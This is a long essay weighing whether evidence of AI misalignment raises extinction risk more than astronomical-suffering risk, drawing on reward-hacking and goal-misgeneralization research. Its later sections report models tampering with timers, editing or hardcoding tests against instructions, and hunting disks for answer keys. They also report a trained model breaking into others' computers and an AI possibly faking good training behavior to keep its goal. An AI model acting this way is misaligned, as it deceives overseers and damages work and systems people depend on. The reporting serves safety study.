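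Bostrom himself pointed out that an AI would discard its simulations once they stopped being informative. Simulations also use computing power that the AI could put toward its real goal. A capable AI may find ways to predict people well without simulating anything like a whole person. It would also have much less reason to predict people if humans were extinct.

If an AI ran a thousand simulations of each of eight billion people for a year during a takeover, the simulations would contain eight trillion years of experience. If much of that experience was miserable, running them would be a horrifying crime, but the suffering might still be small next to all the animal suffering in Earth's history, and so fall short of an s-risk. To cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk, the AI would probably have to run many more simulations or keep them going long after the takeover.

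Some goals might give an AI reason to run vast simulations, which could contain suffering. An AI that only has to make ten paperclips can always use more resources to become slightly more certain that there are ten. Gloor argued in 2016 that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, could devote much more of its resources to useful computation than one whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. It might use a galaxy's worth of computing to study possible threats, including by simulating the histories of alien civilizations. So modest goals could be worse in this respect, even though they sound safer.

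**Experiments.** An AI might also create minds to learn how minds work in general. Sotala and Gloor describe simulated people being placed in various situations for research in psychology or sociology. Some of those situations would presumably be unpleasant, since an AI might want to know how people respond to threats or pain.

Experiments on minds that can suffer are an unlikely source of suffering on a cosmic scale, because an AI need not run more of them as its territory grows. Adding subjects to an experiment has steeply diminishing returns. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many subjects, so a million subjects are only about thirty times as precise as a thousand. The AI can also reuse its results. Once it has learned how fear works, it can send the answer to every star system it occupies instead of repeating the experiment in each. The exception would be an AI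 that keeps finding new questions it can answer only by experimenting on suffering minds.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, uses the term *suffering subroutines* for parts of a larger system that suffer while doing their jobs. An AI spread across many stars could not direct everything from one place, because signals would take years to arrive. It would need agents that can act and learn on their own, and these agents might learn from something like pain.

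Workers are the most worrying of the three, because an AI needs them wherever and for as long as it operates. A thousand times as much territory could mean a thousand times as many workers, so the limits on simulations and experiments don't apply to workers.

This kind of suffering might be limited because useful workers may not need to suffer. A thermostat corrects its errors without any apparent distress. Many learning programs would behave just as they do now if you added a constant to all their rewards, which would turn every punishment into a smaller reward. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would move from good states to better ones and never feel pain. An AI might also train one worker, stop its learning and copy it, in which case most of the copies might have no use for pain.

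But an indifferent AI would give its workers whatever experiences took the fewest resources to produce, whether blissful or miserable, and we don't know which those are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because one injury can prevent an animal from ever having offspring again, while no single meal does nearly as much good. Designed minds would not have to inherit this imbalance, which is a reason to doubt that they would be as prone to suffering as animals, but it doesn't show that they would be happy.

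An AI might also use suffering as a threat, but this works only if the target cares about suffering. Threatening to torture simulated people gains nothing against a rival that cares only about paperclips, and threatening to destroy its paperclips would work better. If every powerful agent is indifferent to suffering, they have little reason to threaten each other with it.

### What a small probability changes

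The argument gives good reasons to think that misaligned AI is much more likely to cause extinction than astronomical suffering, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of astronomical suffering anywhere near 10⁻⁶⁰. That chance depends heavily on whether the capable workers that need the fewest resources would suffer. Since we don't know whether they would, one in a hundred or one in ten thousand seems easier to defend.

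Suppose both outcomes require misalignment, and misaligned AI is hundreds of times as likely to cause extinction as astronomical suffering. A finding that makes misalignment more likely then adds hundreds of times as many percentage points to the risk of extinction as to the risk of astronomical suffering. In this sense the findings mainly raise extinction risk, and anyone who cares only about the increase in percentage points can reasonably focus on extinction.

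Yet a finding of misalignment still raises both risks by the same factor, as long as it gives no information about what misaligned AI does. To show that the risk of astronomical suffering rises by a smaller factor, defenders of the narrow-target argument need further evidence, for example that the findings make indifferent goals more likely relative to other kinds of misalignment, or that astronomical suffering can easily come about without misalignment.

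The second option has the strange implication that, if AI under human control were more likely than misaligned AI to lead to astronomical suffering, evidence of misalignment would be reason to think such suffering slightly less likely. An AI that killed everyone would also stop people from using obedient AI to create something worse.

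## The case that suffering comes mostly from AI that is controlled or nearly aligned

Some writers who worry about astronomical suffering are more afraid of an AI that does what people want, or almost does, than of one with alien goals. An AI with alien goals has little reason to care whether minds exist. People do care, because they want company, servants, entertainment and descendants, and some of them want revenge. If most of the risk of astronomical suffering comes from AI that people control, or from AI that has nearly all of their values, then evidence of misalignment raises the estimated risk of extinction but might leave the estimated risk of astronomical suffering unchanged or even lower it.

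### Suffering that needs no misalignment

The simplest case is a cruel ruler with an obedient AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide, which doesn't expect solving alignment to be enough to prevent s-risks, draws a parallel with the dictators of the past. Those dictators depended on soldiers, jailers and informers, who could refuse orders or change sides, while obedient machines would not. The forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* argues that many people's preferences now steer society, and that this mixture is more moderate and more reliably benevolent than the preferences of one random person. It warns that AI could let a single sociopath steer society instead.

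Such a ruler wouldn't have to enjoy cruelty. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that many religious believers have long regarded eternal torture as just. Someone who believed this and could build a hell might see it as a duty to do so. Still, torturing a million enemies on Earth would fall far short of an s-risk.

Neglect may be a bigger danger than cruelty. Nobody set up factory farms to make animals suffer, yet the Center on Long-Term Risk guide suggests that they plausibly account for a large fraction of all suffering in Earth's history. An AI that faithfully served the same priorities could repeat this on other planets. An article from the Center for Reducing Suffering reports that AI governance systematically leaves out animals' interests, and warns that AI could lock in such values. Digital minds might fare worse than animals, since a suffering program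 may have no face or voice to arouse sympathy. These mistakes would also be hard to correct once people had settled space, because civilizations separated by astronomical distances would struggle to coordinate.

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* gives examples for each of its three categories of AI-driven suffering:

- **Human misuse of AI** includes government repression, more efficient factory farming, and AI systems that suffer as a by-product of work people give them.
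- **Uncontrolled misaligned AI** might exploit humans as resources, inflict suffering to make them comply, or kill them.
- **Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values** might lock in the status quo, spread factory farms and wildlife, or replicate lives that contain severe, chronic suffering.

The paper puts the most emphasis on uncontrolled AI with flawed values, which it describes as overlooked. But it lists scenarios without indicating how likely they are, and many of them, such as job losses and addictive products, fall far short of astronomical suffering. The list also includes the "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life, which would be extinction.

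The categories help show which findings matter. An experiment in which a model learns the wrong goal is evidence for uncontrolled misaligned AI and, if anything, evidence against an AI that faithfully holds our flawed values. An experiment in which a model resists shutdown could also be evidence for suffering under flawed values, because an AI that holds exactly the values we gave it might still resist being switched off.

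Human control also gives some grounds for optimism. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* points out that most people would like sentient beings to have good lives if it doesn't cost too much, and that technology keeps making this cheaper. One commenter adds that most bad values rest on mistakes about facts or moral philosophy, which further reflection should correct. Another doubts that people will want their mistakes corrected, because many have shown loyalty to their group by refusing to talk to skeptics, and in future they might show it by asking their AIs to make their beliefs permanent. I do not expect either tendency to win everywhere, and an s-risk could arise even if only a small part of a huge civilization went wrong.

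### Tomasik's made-up numbers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik tries to compare the suffering that an uncontrolled AI would cause with the suffering in a future shaped by human values. He uses arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented, and says that he made the numbers up.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
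|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines in workers and other programs | −20 | −30 |
| Painful experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | – | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | – | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
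| Ways to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Human empathy might lead to kinder designs for worker programs, but Tomasik still estimates that they would suffer more in a human-inspired future than under a paperclip-making AI. Human values are varied and need constant computation, while a paperclip needs none once it is made. He also suspects that paperclip factories would be mostly mechanical, with a few intelligent supervisors, which partly answers the worry that an indifferent AI would need more suffering workers wherever it expanded.

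Tomasik gives experiments a large number in both columns because some systems, such as brains and ecosystems, may be too complex to predict without simulating them in detail. An uncontrolled AI would have no qualms about running these simulations without anything like anesthesia, though humans might have some, as they do about animal research. His −10 for strange projects, which he marks with a question mark, covers cases such as an AI spending all its resources on physics in the hope of finding a button that gives it astronomically more of what it wants.

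The largest number that applies only to humans is for simulations they would enjoy or value. Tomasik imagines violent video games with conscious monsters, and a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects that really suffer. Most such simulations might be pleasant, but there could be a great many of them. The numbers for changing the universe itself are for unlikely outcomes with huge stakes. The number for humans is slightly better because some people would object to, for instance, re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos.

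With totals this close, the probability of misalignment hardly affects expected suffering. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, expected suffering falls from about 224.6 units to 220.9, or by less than 2%. Even going from certainty that AI will be aligned to certainty that it won't be would reduce expected suffering by only 8%.

However, the near-tie depends on numbers that Tomasik says have "huge error bars". If we halve the −100 for simulations that people value, the human-inspired future comes out better by about 32 units. If we drop experiments from both columns, because an AI could reuse its results, the human-inspired future comes out worse by about 38. Tomasik also says that an AI whose goal is to minimize something, such as cancer, might want to shrink the universe, which would change its −100 to perhaps +50 and bring its total to −60. The estimates therefore show how someone could be unsure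 which future contains more suffering, not that the two contain similar amounts. Someone who is unsure has little reason to expect more suffering on learning that AI is likely to be misaligned.

The same reasoning applies to the probability of astronomical suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that astronomical suffering has a probability of 0.002 if AI is misaligned and 0.01 if it isn't. When the probability of misalignment rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of suffering falls from 0.0084 to 0.0068 under the update formula. If extinction requires misalignment, the probability of extinction doubles.

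The claim that an AI with an arbitrary goal would be unlikely to create suffering minds fits this view. The more confident we are in that claim, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from people. But the claim alone doesn't make human control more dangerous than such an AI. Someone who trusts future people to treat digital minds decently could accept it and still think suffering is even less likely under aligned AI.

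### Near misses

Here, a "near miss" means an AI whose goals come close to human values but err in a way that produces suffering. The Reducing Suffering essay gives two deliberately simplified examples.

In the first, which Tomasik calls *SignFlip*, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value and is supposed to maximize it, but a cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake changes a plus to a minus, so the AI minimizes it instead. It would then fill every galaxy it could reach with suffering. The same error would be much less dangerous if the description of human values were garbled, because the opposite of a garbled goal is usually another garbled goal.

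Tomasik compares this to an email from the 2016 US presidential election. Hackers had sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. A colleague who checked it meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers then got into Podesta's account, whereas typing gibberish would have done no harm.

In *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be far less concentrated than after a sign flip, since the AI isn't aiming for it. Tomasik's essay on future suffering suggests one way such minds could arise, in which the AI leaves out detail to save computing power and its imperfect copies of humans go mad.

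Both examples count as misalignment, but whether findings of misalignment make them more likely depends on the kind of misalignment found. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will be aligned, a 10% chance of a near miss, and a 30% chance that its goals will have nothing to do with ours. Suppose also that the chance of astronomical suffering is 5% after a near miss and 0.1% in each of the other two cases. The total chance of such suffering is then 0.59%.

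A finding that moves ten percentage points from alignment to near misses raises the probability of suffering from 0.0059 to 0.0108. If the ten points go from alignment to unrelated goals, the probability of suffering stays at 0.0059. In both cases, the probability of misalignment rises from 40% to 50%. A finding that moves five points from near misses to unrelated goals lowers the probability of suffering to about 0.0035 but leaves the probability of misalignment at 40%.

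Tomasik draws near-miss risk as a curve that rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. He compares it to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between. Near misses are very unlikely with no alignment research, because AI ends up with something like a paperclip goal, and they don't happen with perfect research, because AI shares our values.

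Nobody knows where the peak is or which side of it we are on. If alignment methods are still crude, a finding that they work even less well than we thought would mean that we are further from the peak and near-miss risk is lower than we thought. If the methods are already good, the same finding would mean that we are closer to the peak and the risk is higher.

Tomasik stresses that the curve also leaves out every other source of suffering, and he doesn't claim that near-miss AIs are worse overall. An AI that had absorbed most human values might know to avoid the most extreme agony, while one that cared only about paperclips would have no reason not to simulate it. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what sentience is and create fewer minds than an aligned AI would. So even if a little alignment research increases near-miss risk, it could still reduce the total risk of suffering.

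### How likely is a sign flip?

An often-discussed guess comes from *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum thread prompted by a real sign error in a language model's training. One participant first put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after another participant argued that developers would notice the problem and turn the system off.

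This is an informal guess about sign errors, and it doesn't cover *MisconfiguredMinds* or other near misses. The participant who made the argument about switching off gave a much lower figure, under one in a million, for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, trains on the reverse of the intended goal, and kills everyone before anybody notices. Most such systems would fail to learn. The participant took the risk more seriously for an AI that already knew a great deal about the world before developers inserted a goal that it followed literally. Today's language models fall between the two, because they learn a great deal from text before developers train their behavior, but developers don't insert their goals as a line of code.

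Such tiny probabilities matter because a sign flip would be so extreme. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, and that an AI that maximized suffering would create that maximum. A one-in-a-million chance of a sign flip would then add as much expected suffering as the default future contains, and a 1 in 30,000 chance would add about 33 times as much. He calls this calculation simplistic, and it assumes that the AI gains control of everything within reach and has an accurate idea of what to reverse.

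An AI can't pursue the exact opposite of human values, a failure called a sign flip, unless developers have first given it a nearly perfect description of those values. Evidence that AI systems tend to learn crude substitutes for what developers wanted is therefore evidence against a sign flip, even though it is evidence for misalignment.

### The dartboard

People who want to prevent suffering might wonder whether to support alignment research if it can turn a harmless goal, such as making paperclips, into a near miss. In an online discussion, an AI safety researcher compared alignment research to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what we want, and hitting it scores a lot of points. Some other parts of the board have large negative scores, because an AI whose goals vaguely resemble ours could cause astronomical suffering. A dart that misses the board scores zero, because an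 AI with a random goal probably creates no minds.

Improving alignment could make outcomes worse if AI would otherwise have goals unrelated to ours, because the result could be an AI that is only nearly aligned. The researcher replied that AI will have goals at least loosely related to ours anyway. Every developer wants AI to do what the developer wants, whether or not they worry about extinction, and the obvious techniques will be enough to get that far. From there, the researcher argued, better alignment brings AI's goals closer to ours and reduces both extinction risk and suffering risk.

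The researcher admitted that this reply depends on how people build AI. With some designs, a system might develop its own goal during training, one as random as wanting everything in its field of view to be white. Its goal would then be far from what the developers intended, even if they had made a reasonable effort to align it.

The person who had started the discussion wasn't convinced, even assuming that every AI would have goals at least somewhat close to human ones. If moving from random goals toward human ones can increase suffering, they saw no reason for the effect to stop at that point. An AI that shares more of our values may be more interested in creating sentient beings, and so create more that could suffer. It may also give other powerful agents more reason to threaten those beings. These dangers could keep growing until the AI is quite close to fully aligned.

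Both positions are coherent, because the analogy doesn't specify where the negative scores are. If scores get steadily worse toward the edge, better aim always helps, and evidence that our aim is bad should raise our estimates of both risks. If the negative scores form a ring close to the bullseye, improving a poor throw could make the outcome worse before making it better. The reply shows that developers' ordinary incentives make a complete miss less likely. That is a good reason not to think that only alignment researchers create near misses, but it doesn't show that the worst scores are far from the center.

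### If humans survive

One commenter on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* thinks that, if humans don't go extinct, the most likely outcome is a single AI in control of the world that narrowly missed alignment and causes a great deal of suffering. Another uses Bayes' theorem to argue that if humans are still around, their AI is probably aligned, because misaligned AI usually kills everyone, aligned AI doesn't, and alignment isn't very unlikely.

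Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 40% chance of being misaligned, and that humans survive misaligned AI one time in twenty and aligned AI every time. The chance that AI is misaligned and humans survive is then 2%, and the chance that it is aligned and they survive is 60%. If humans survive, the chance that the AI is misaligned is only about 3%.

Survivors are likely to be so few because a "person" is complicated to specify. An AI whose goal is to keep its reward signal on, for example, can do that without keeping any people. An AI taken over by an inner process with alien goals can also pursue those goals without people.

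The first commenter rejects the numbers but not the theorem. On this view, very few possible AIs would be fully aligned, and many more would be partly aligned, keeping people alive but leaving out something they need. Human values have many parts, and missing one or two might be enough to make life bad. If full alignment has a 2% chance, and misaligned AI spares humans one time in five, then about nine in ten futures with surviving humans have misaligned AI.

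A further comment gives some support to the view that suffering comes mostly from partly aligned AI. In a ruthless competition between AI systems, humans would be a burden, and the systems would soon get rid of them. If humans survive a bad future, whatever makes the AI keep them alive is a kind of alignment, even if incomplete. But most survivors wouldn't necessarily suffer. An AI might protect people but deny them political power, or forbid them to leave Earth, without making their lives miserable.

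Findings of misalignment make some futures that contain suffering more likely and others less likely. If a misaligned AI spares humans one time in twenty, as in the earlier example, raising the probability of misalignment from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles both the chance of extinction, from 0.19 to 0.38, and the chance of surviving under misaligned AI, from 0.01 to 0.02. The chance of living with aligned AI falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so any suffering that depends on obedient AI becomes a quarter less likely. Whether total suffering rises or falls therefore depends on how much survivors would suffer under partly aligned AI, compared with how much suffering people would cause with AI that obeys them.

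Astronomical suffering may not require human survivors. One commenter suggested that AI systems competing for resources might themselves be able to suffer, in reply to another who had assumed that a terrible future must have people in it. The other commenter doubted this because an AI intelligent enough to see why it should preserve itself would gain nothing from pain. If that reasoning is wrong, the probabilities given human survival leave out the suffering that could occur in a future without humans.

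## What specification gaming and goal misgeneralization show about an AI's goals

Hardly any of a misaligned AI's goals will involve minds if those goals are more or less random, but more of them might if they are distorted versions of what people asked for. Experiments on specification gaming and goal misgeneralization help distinguish these possibilities, because researchers know which goal they intended and can compare it with the one the system pursued.

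### How a proxy goes wrong

Developers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something that usually goes along with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, gives the examples of user ratings as a stand-in for helpfulness and passed tests as a stand-in for working code. In an early case from the survey, researchers wanted a simulated claw to grab a ball, and a human observer judged whether it had. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked to the observer like a grab.

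Roughly, this kind of result comes about as follows:

1. The developers want the claw to hold the ball, but the reward depends on what the observer sees.
2. The claw tries many movements. A few end in a real grab, and others only look like one.
3. Both kinds earn the reward, so training makes both more likely.
4. Hovering is easier than grabbing, so the claw earns the reward more often by hovering.
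5. With further training, hovering crowds out the attempts to grab.

In specification gaming, the training algorithm works correctly, and searching harder for high scores makes exploits more likely. Suppose one attempt in a hundred uses an exploit, and exploits always score higher than doing the task as intended. If training keeps the best of ten attempts, the chance that it keeps an exploit is about 10%, rising to over 99% if it keeps the best of 500.

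In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measure the result in computer code. They asked AI agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that used the features together. The gap is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code, instead produced 2,900 lines that memorized the test inputs. But the gap also includes honest mistakes, since an agent can fail the hidden tests because it isn't good enough to make the features work together.

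### Language models that game their tests

The agent that steered the boat in circles had no concept of a race, but language models usually know what people want from them, so ignorance no longer explains the behavior. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator, describes asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and it interfered with the timer so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan was in line with the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

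The rate of cheating varied widely with the task. It was 0.7% across one of METR's collections of tasks, but about 30% in another, where o3 could read all of the scoring code. On one task in the second collection, o3 cheated in every run. Rogero reprints METR's results for a task on which o3 cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions left the rate at 80%, and other requests produced rates between 70% and 95%. o3 clearly kept cheating despite these requests, though with only 20 runs for each wording, the differences between the rates may be noise.

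METR had to judge from the transcripts which runs were cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty by making it impossible to pass honestly. They took ordinary programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a prime-checking function to report that 7 isn't prime. They told the models to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so any model that passed had violated its instructions.

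On the impossible tasks from large, realistic software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained puzzles with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or created an object that evaluated as equal to anything it was compared with.

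Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, one model was a later version of the other, with additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later version gamed its instructions more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%.

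The researchers also tested models outside programming. One test checked whether a customer service assistant, which had to send every customer a link to rate its performance, left out the link more often when the customer was angry. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Averaged over the four pairs, the extra training raised the rate of gaming by 301% on programming tasks but by only 43% on the others. The increase was larger on programming tasks because much of the training had used programming problems.

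Comparisons between generations of models don't show a steady trend. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating among successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. Most of the cheating they found was looking up the official solution in the project's stored history. Among tasks that both models in each comparison had passed, the share with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

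The newest models also solved fewer of the tasks on which their predecessors had cheated, and unsolved tasks are left out of the comparison. This explains little of the fall in cheating among Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. But Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because they hadn't made sure that every model had the same access to the stored history and the internet.

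Removing the answers doesn't always stop models from looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 hard programming problems after deleting the later project history and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers. They typically worked honestly until they got stuck, then searched the project's history, the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the disk. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. METR saw similar behavior in o3, which on one task often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist.

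In these last cases, the models gained nothing by cheating. They looked for answers where they had presumably been during training, so their behavior is much like goal misgeneralization.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that started each level on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

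For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles. The reward was correctly specified, since it had always been for the coin. Further experiments suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall.

The agent kept its skill because each training level had a different layout. A memorized sequence of jumps would have failed, so the agent had to learn how to deal with obstacles in general. But the coin's position never varied, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. More training on such levels could not have favored the first over the second. Going right was probably also easier to learn, since it doesn't require recognizing a coin.

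Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the system that chose the agent's moves had learned a different proxy from the part that predicted its reward, so it may be too simple to say that the agent had a single wrong goal. The agent also missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin were invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, suggests that a small advantage like this might come simply from being good at avoiding monsters and lava.

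Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same pattern in other systems. They showed a language model ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. In another experiment, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. After the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though its input showed it was losing points.

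A recent experiment with language models closely resembles CoinRun. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose answers by their position, and this affected its choices even on kinds of questions it had never seen in training.

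### How far the learned goals are from the intended ones

These findings are some evidence that advanced AI will be misaligned. The experiments on language models are better evidence than the boat example because they show that a system can understand what people want and still do something else. They also link this behavior to a kind of training that developers use to make models more capable. The findings raise the probability we should assign to both extinction and astronomical suffering, to the extent that both depend on misalignment.

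The experiments also tell us something about the kind of misalignment, so misalignment doesn't completely screen them off from what happens afterwards. The learned goals are all close to the training task:

| Intended goal | Goal the system appeared to pursue | What the learned goal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Reach the right-hand end | A level with a right-hand end |
| Write code that follows the instructions | Pass the tests | A test |
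| Answer the question correctly | Choose answer A | A list of answers |
| Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | A partner, which can be a program |
| Work out a sum with as few questions as possible | Ask a question, then work out the sum | Someone or something that answers |
| Serve every customer | Get high ratings | Someone or something that gives ratings |

Each learned goal on this list involves something that went along with success in training. Goals drawn at random from all possible goals would not look like this. Even very strange results can have this kind of explanation. Rogero recounts how several versions of ChatGPT started mentioning goblins often. This was hard to predict, but OpenAI traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

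*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with similar results. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke into other organizations' computers to steal an answer key. But its only goal appeared to be a high score on the current task. It behaved well when there was no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or to earn rewards beyond that task. So an AI can do things that nobody asked for, and cause a lot of damage, while its goal stays very close to what its training rewarded.

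Anthropic's safety report on an ordinary model, Claude Mythos Preview, likewise found "no sign of unexpected coherent goals", according to the summary *Reward Hacking*.

All this weakens the random-goal argument, at least as a description of how AI systems get their goals. It doesn't follow that astronomical suffering is much more likely, because a goal can be close to the training task without being close to human values. In CoinRun, "go right" matched "get the coin" in every training level but had nothing to do with coins. Similarly, years of work on helpful assistants can produce a goal of passing tests that includes nothing about the people the assistants were supposed to help. An AI that filled a galaxy with passed tests would need computers, but its goal wouldn't require anyone to feel anything. It might still use suffering workers or simulations to reach that goal, just as a paperclip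 maximizer might.

To produce a near miss, an AI's goal would have to involve minds and get something about them wrong. Some proxies come closer to this than a passed test. Shah and colleagues describe an early assistant, InstructGPT, whose developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It behaved as if its goal were to be informative even when that was harmful, and an AI with that goal might seek an audience. An AI whose goal was to get high ratings might seek people to give them, whether out of happiness or fear. But a simple program can give ratings too, and if the AI accepted those, it would have no reason to keep any people.

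How much this matters depends on what share of learned goals involve minds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misaligned AI leads to astronomical suffering 2% of the time if its goal involves minds and 0.1% of the time otherwise. If 5% of misaligned systems have goals that involve minds, the chance of astronomical suffering given misalignment is about 0.2%. If 20% do, it is about 0.5%. A finding that doubled the estimated probability of misalignment and also raised the estimated share from 5% to 20% would therefore raise the estimated risk of astronomical suffering almost fivefold, but it would only double the estimated risk of extinction if the chance of extinction given misalignment stayed the same.

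The experiments so far don't support an increase like that. Most of them concern games and programming, and the proxies found in them are mostly things like tests and positions, which may be because these are easy for researchers to measure. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect gaming outside programming to increase more once developers train models on a wider range of tasks. If those tasks include keeping people company or managing employees, the proxies will more often involve people's reactions, and the share could rise.

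An AI that cares only about its score on the current task would gain little from controlling a galaxy. Evidence that misaligned systems are usually like this would make both extinction and astronomical suffering less likely for any given probability of misalignment, since either would normally require the AI to have longer-term aims.

The other reason is that good performance in training may not reveal an AI's goals. The CoinRun agent couldn't have faked the goal of collecting coins, but a much more capable AI with an unrelated goal could do well in training, or even cheat in it, to stop developers from changing that goal, a possibility METR raises. It would look just like an AI whose goal was the reward. The evidence against random goals is therefore weakest for the systems that could cause either catastrophe.

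### Are these just bugs?

Developers can often reduce these problems once they know about them, so the results can look like mere bugs in narrow tasks. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of one set of puzzles when the researchers asked it to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, but on only 1% when they told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the more realistic problems, giving it a way to ask for human help reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%.

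*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports similar success with a written policy and a way to report faulty tasks, which together cut cheating across eight models from 23.6% to 5.3%. Six of the eight stopped cheating altogether. On a set of impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but it still cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20% after a warning, compared with 45% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

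These results are good evidence that models cheat partly because nobody has given them an acceptable way to fail. They are weaker evidence that we could correct a wrong goal in a powerful AI. To fix CoinRun, the researchers had to know that the position of the coin was the problem. With a system that does millions of different things, developers would have to anticipate the relevant difference between training and use, or notice the failure while they could still correct it. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe.

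A common reply to the objection is that more capable systems will find more exploits, so the problem will grow faster than the fixes. Some of the evidence supports this. When Luo and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found one task on which only the older model cheated and 70 on which only the newer one did. Rogero also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the website Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests, which the system controlling the boat was not capable of doing.

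But more capable models don't always cheat more. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and hidden tests, although this may only mean that they made fewer honest mistakes. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that on science and mathematics problems, weaker models cheated more often when they couldn't solve a problem properly, while stronger models were more likely to get credit for a wrongly obtained answer. Cheating also fell sharply in the newest models on SWE-Bench Pro, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the reply were right, unless differences in access explain it.

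It may not make sense to talk about how much a model cheats in general, because the amount can depend heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports results for four recent models on two older tests of cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench and on at most 2% in EvilGenie.

Difficulty predicts cheating more consistently than capability does. Gui's models mostly looked for answers on the hardest problems, and the models in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also cheated more on harder tasks. In SpecBench, the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. A better model can solve more of today's problems without cheating, but people will give it harder ones. That would explain why cheating can fall on an old test and return on a new one. It is also a reason to expect cheating on the most ambitious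 projects, where people are least able to check the work.

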